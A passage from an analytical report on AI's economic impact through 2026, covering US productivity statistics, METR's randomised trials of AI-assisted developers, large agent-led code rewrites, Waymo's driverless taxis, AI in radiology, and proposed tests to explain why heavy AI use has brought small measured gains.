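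By October 2026 Goldman Sachs had found that employment grew more slowly in American non-manufacturing industries where more firms used AI. This correlation can't show whether the AI use or the slower growth came first. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that technology companies which blamed AI for layoffs had simply hired too many people around the time of the pandemic.

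### National productivity

As of December 2026, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put growth in US output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, or about 1.2% in the quarter itself. This was the fastest growth since 2020. Hours worked were flat, so all of it came from higher output.

Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, cautions that quarterly productivity is volatile, and the previous quarter's rate was only 2.1%. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.4%. Shortly before the revision, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put growth over the same twelve months at 2.1%. This routine correction of 0.3 percentage points was about as large as any effect AI might plausibly have had in a year.

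The longer trend offers little evidence that AI has raised productivity growth. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has only returned to normal. EIG, an American policy research group, points out that the pickup began when AI investment was still small and people were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. Carollo and colleagues also think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

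Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Productivity grew 2.3% a year over that period, which raised it about six points more than growth of 1.5% would have. On his estimate, AI accounts for roughly a twelfth of that difference. Mihov, who is more pessimistic, told Yicai in July that the growth of 2024 and 2025 hadn't come from total factor productivity, which he said was falling in 2026. He spoke before the strong third quarter.

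The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the American information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy. The sector's average growth since 2010 was already 7.68%, so the latest figure is about six points above its average. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers. It also includes data centres, which need a lot of equipment and very few staff, so its output per worker would rise as companies built more of them, even if nobody in publishing or telecommunications worked any faster.

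### Developers who thought they were faster

Software is where AI should show the clearest gains, so a negative result there in July 2025 attracted a lot of attention. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers, working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

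The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from a chatbot, and the projects were large, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of the code that AI generated. The trial shows that people can be badly wrong about the time they save, which is a problem for every survey that asks them, including the ones that found savings of 1.6% and 3%. It doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general.

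METR tried again from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

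Both of the newer ranges include zero effect. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think the new results understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

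Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will find no saving. Timing had also become unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

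Several jobs that agents finished in 2026 are so large that errors of this size don't matter. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, reported in July that Claude had converted Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could type. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

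These are selected successes without a control group, and Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December. Rewriting a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows most of what the new one should do and its tests catch many mistakes. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, often had to satisfy unwritten expectations. Still, no tool available in 2015 could have done either job. A rewritten program may do much the same for its users as the old one, so even an enormous saving in labour could barely affect a company's sales.

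### Driverless cars

In October 2015 a car from Google's self-driving project carried a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else inside. The next year Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. In those five years Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public only in part of the Phoenix area.

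In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It hoped to reach a million a week by the end of the year. Uber provided roughly 280 million trips a week worldwide, so even a million would be less than 0.4% of Uber's total.

Waymo's driverless cars appear to be safer than human drivers where they operate. The company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found about 80% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Waymo was judging its own product, but modest errors in the comparison couldn't explain so large a gap. The cars hadn't driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths, since Americans have about one fatal crash per 80 million miles.

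Waymo's cars still need some human help. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Staff respond to requests for help with confusing scenes, while the software does the driving. Too many requests at once can cause delays. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited in the middle of junctions.

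Until about 2020, driverless taxis were delayed mainly because the cars couldn't drive well enough. A car that completes one demonstration may still fail in the many unusual situations that a taxi service meets in a city. Since then, cost and law have mattered more. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. In February 2026, New York's governor dropped a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. Sceptics who said in 2016 that the promised dates were absurd were right, though any who said the cars would never work without a driver were wrong.

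### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists failed differently, because the technology did much of what he expected. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk, so most needed only one radiologist to read them instead of the usual two. This cut readings by 44%, and the clinics found 29% more cancers.

Yet radiologists have done well. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places, radiologist vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Mihov said in July 2026 that hospitals' demand for radiologists had increased because AI lets each one get through far more scans.

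The nature of the job explains much of this. According to Mousa, radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI halved interpretation time, it would free about 18% of their working day, and growing demand for scans could absorb that within a few years. Law and insurance also contribute, because a hospital needs somebody to be responsible for a missed tumour.

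AI's limited ability is also part of the explanation. Most approved programs look for one kind of problem in one kind of image, and general-purpose models were poor at difficult cases until recently. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 hard scans, GPT-5 diagnosed 30% correctly in September 2025, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%. Radiologist employment would have been a very poor measure of this progress.

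### Why heavy use has brought small gains

Slow adoption best explains the national figures. American factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, and personal computers spread through offices in the 1980s but had no visible effect on productivity until the mid-1990s. Fortune (2026) reports that Slok himself has raised the possibility of a "J-curve", in which a new technology at first costs firms more than it earns them. AI is in use for about 6% of working hours, so even a large productivity gain during those hours would raise national productivity only slightly.

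The weakness of this explanation is that its supporters can use it to excuse any result indefinitely. The Danish workplaces with the most thorough programmes should have been furthest along, but their workers earned no more than workers elsewhere. Two years may be too short, but anyone who argues this should say how long would be enough.

Poor measurement hides some of AI's economic effect. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, note that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so its effects have to be estimated indirectly. National output also leaves out most of what people gain from a free chatbot. But bad statistics can't easily explain why executives themselves notice so little. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey of firms that found wide adoption but limited perceived effects on employment or revenue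 per worker. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives reported larger gains than were measured, an overestimate like the one in METR's first trial.

Adoption has been slow partly because AI output is unreliable. Even at OpenAI, agents finished just under half of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. An office can use such an agent only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work. If a job takes 60 minutes to do and 20 to check, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 10 minutes on average, assuming someone redoes each failure from scratch. If checking takes 30 minutes, the agent saves no time. This would explain why AI has helped most with software, where tests make checking quick.

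The arithmetic also implies that gains could arrive suddenly. If checking takes 30 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time saves the office no time, but one that succeeds 90% of the time saves 24 minutes out of every 60. Agents could therefore improve for years before an employer saw any benefit.

The remaining possibility is that most of what people do with AI is worth little. A faster email or a more polished slide may please its author but earn the firm nothing. Slok's report that ordinary companies see no need for the latest models fits this well. But venture-backed companies are spending more and more on AI, so some uses must be worth more, unless these companies are all making the same mistake. The most likely high-value use is AI research itself. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up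 at Anthropic to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A large company could introduce AI in randomly chosen branches a year before the others and publish each branch's output. If the early branches did no better at first but pulled ahead after they reorganised, slow adoption would be the right explanation. If they were still level with the others after several years, its supporters should give it up. Random choice matters because the firms that now adopt AI first tend to be well run anyway.

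Researchers could test for poor measurement by counting completed tasks, such as insurance claims settled, scans read and faults repaired, instead of their monetary value. If those counts per worker rose much faster than official output per worker, official statistics would be leaving out real gains.

Unreliability would show up in records of how long staff spend checking and redoing AI work. If unreliability is the main obstacle, switching to a more reliable model should raise output within weeks, without any reorganisation. METR's pilot with two generations of Claude used a similar design.

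The best test of whether AI has little value would be whether customers stayed once AI companies charged their full costs, including the cost of developing new models. Customers who left would value AI at less than it costs to provide. Researchers could also extend the Danish study at little cost by adding pay records for 2025 and 2026 and newer data on each firm's output, which would cover the years in which AI agents became able to complete long tasks.
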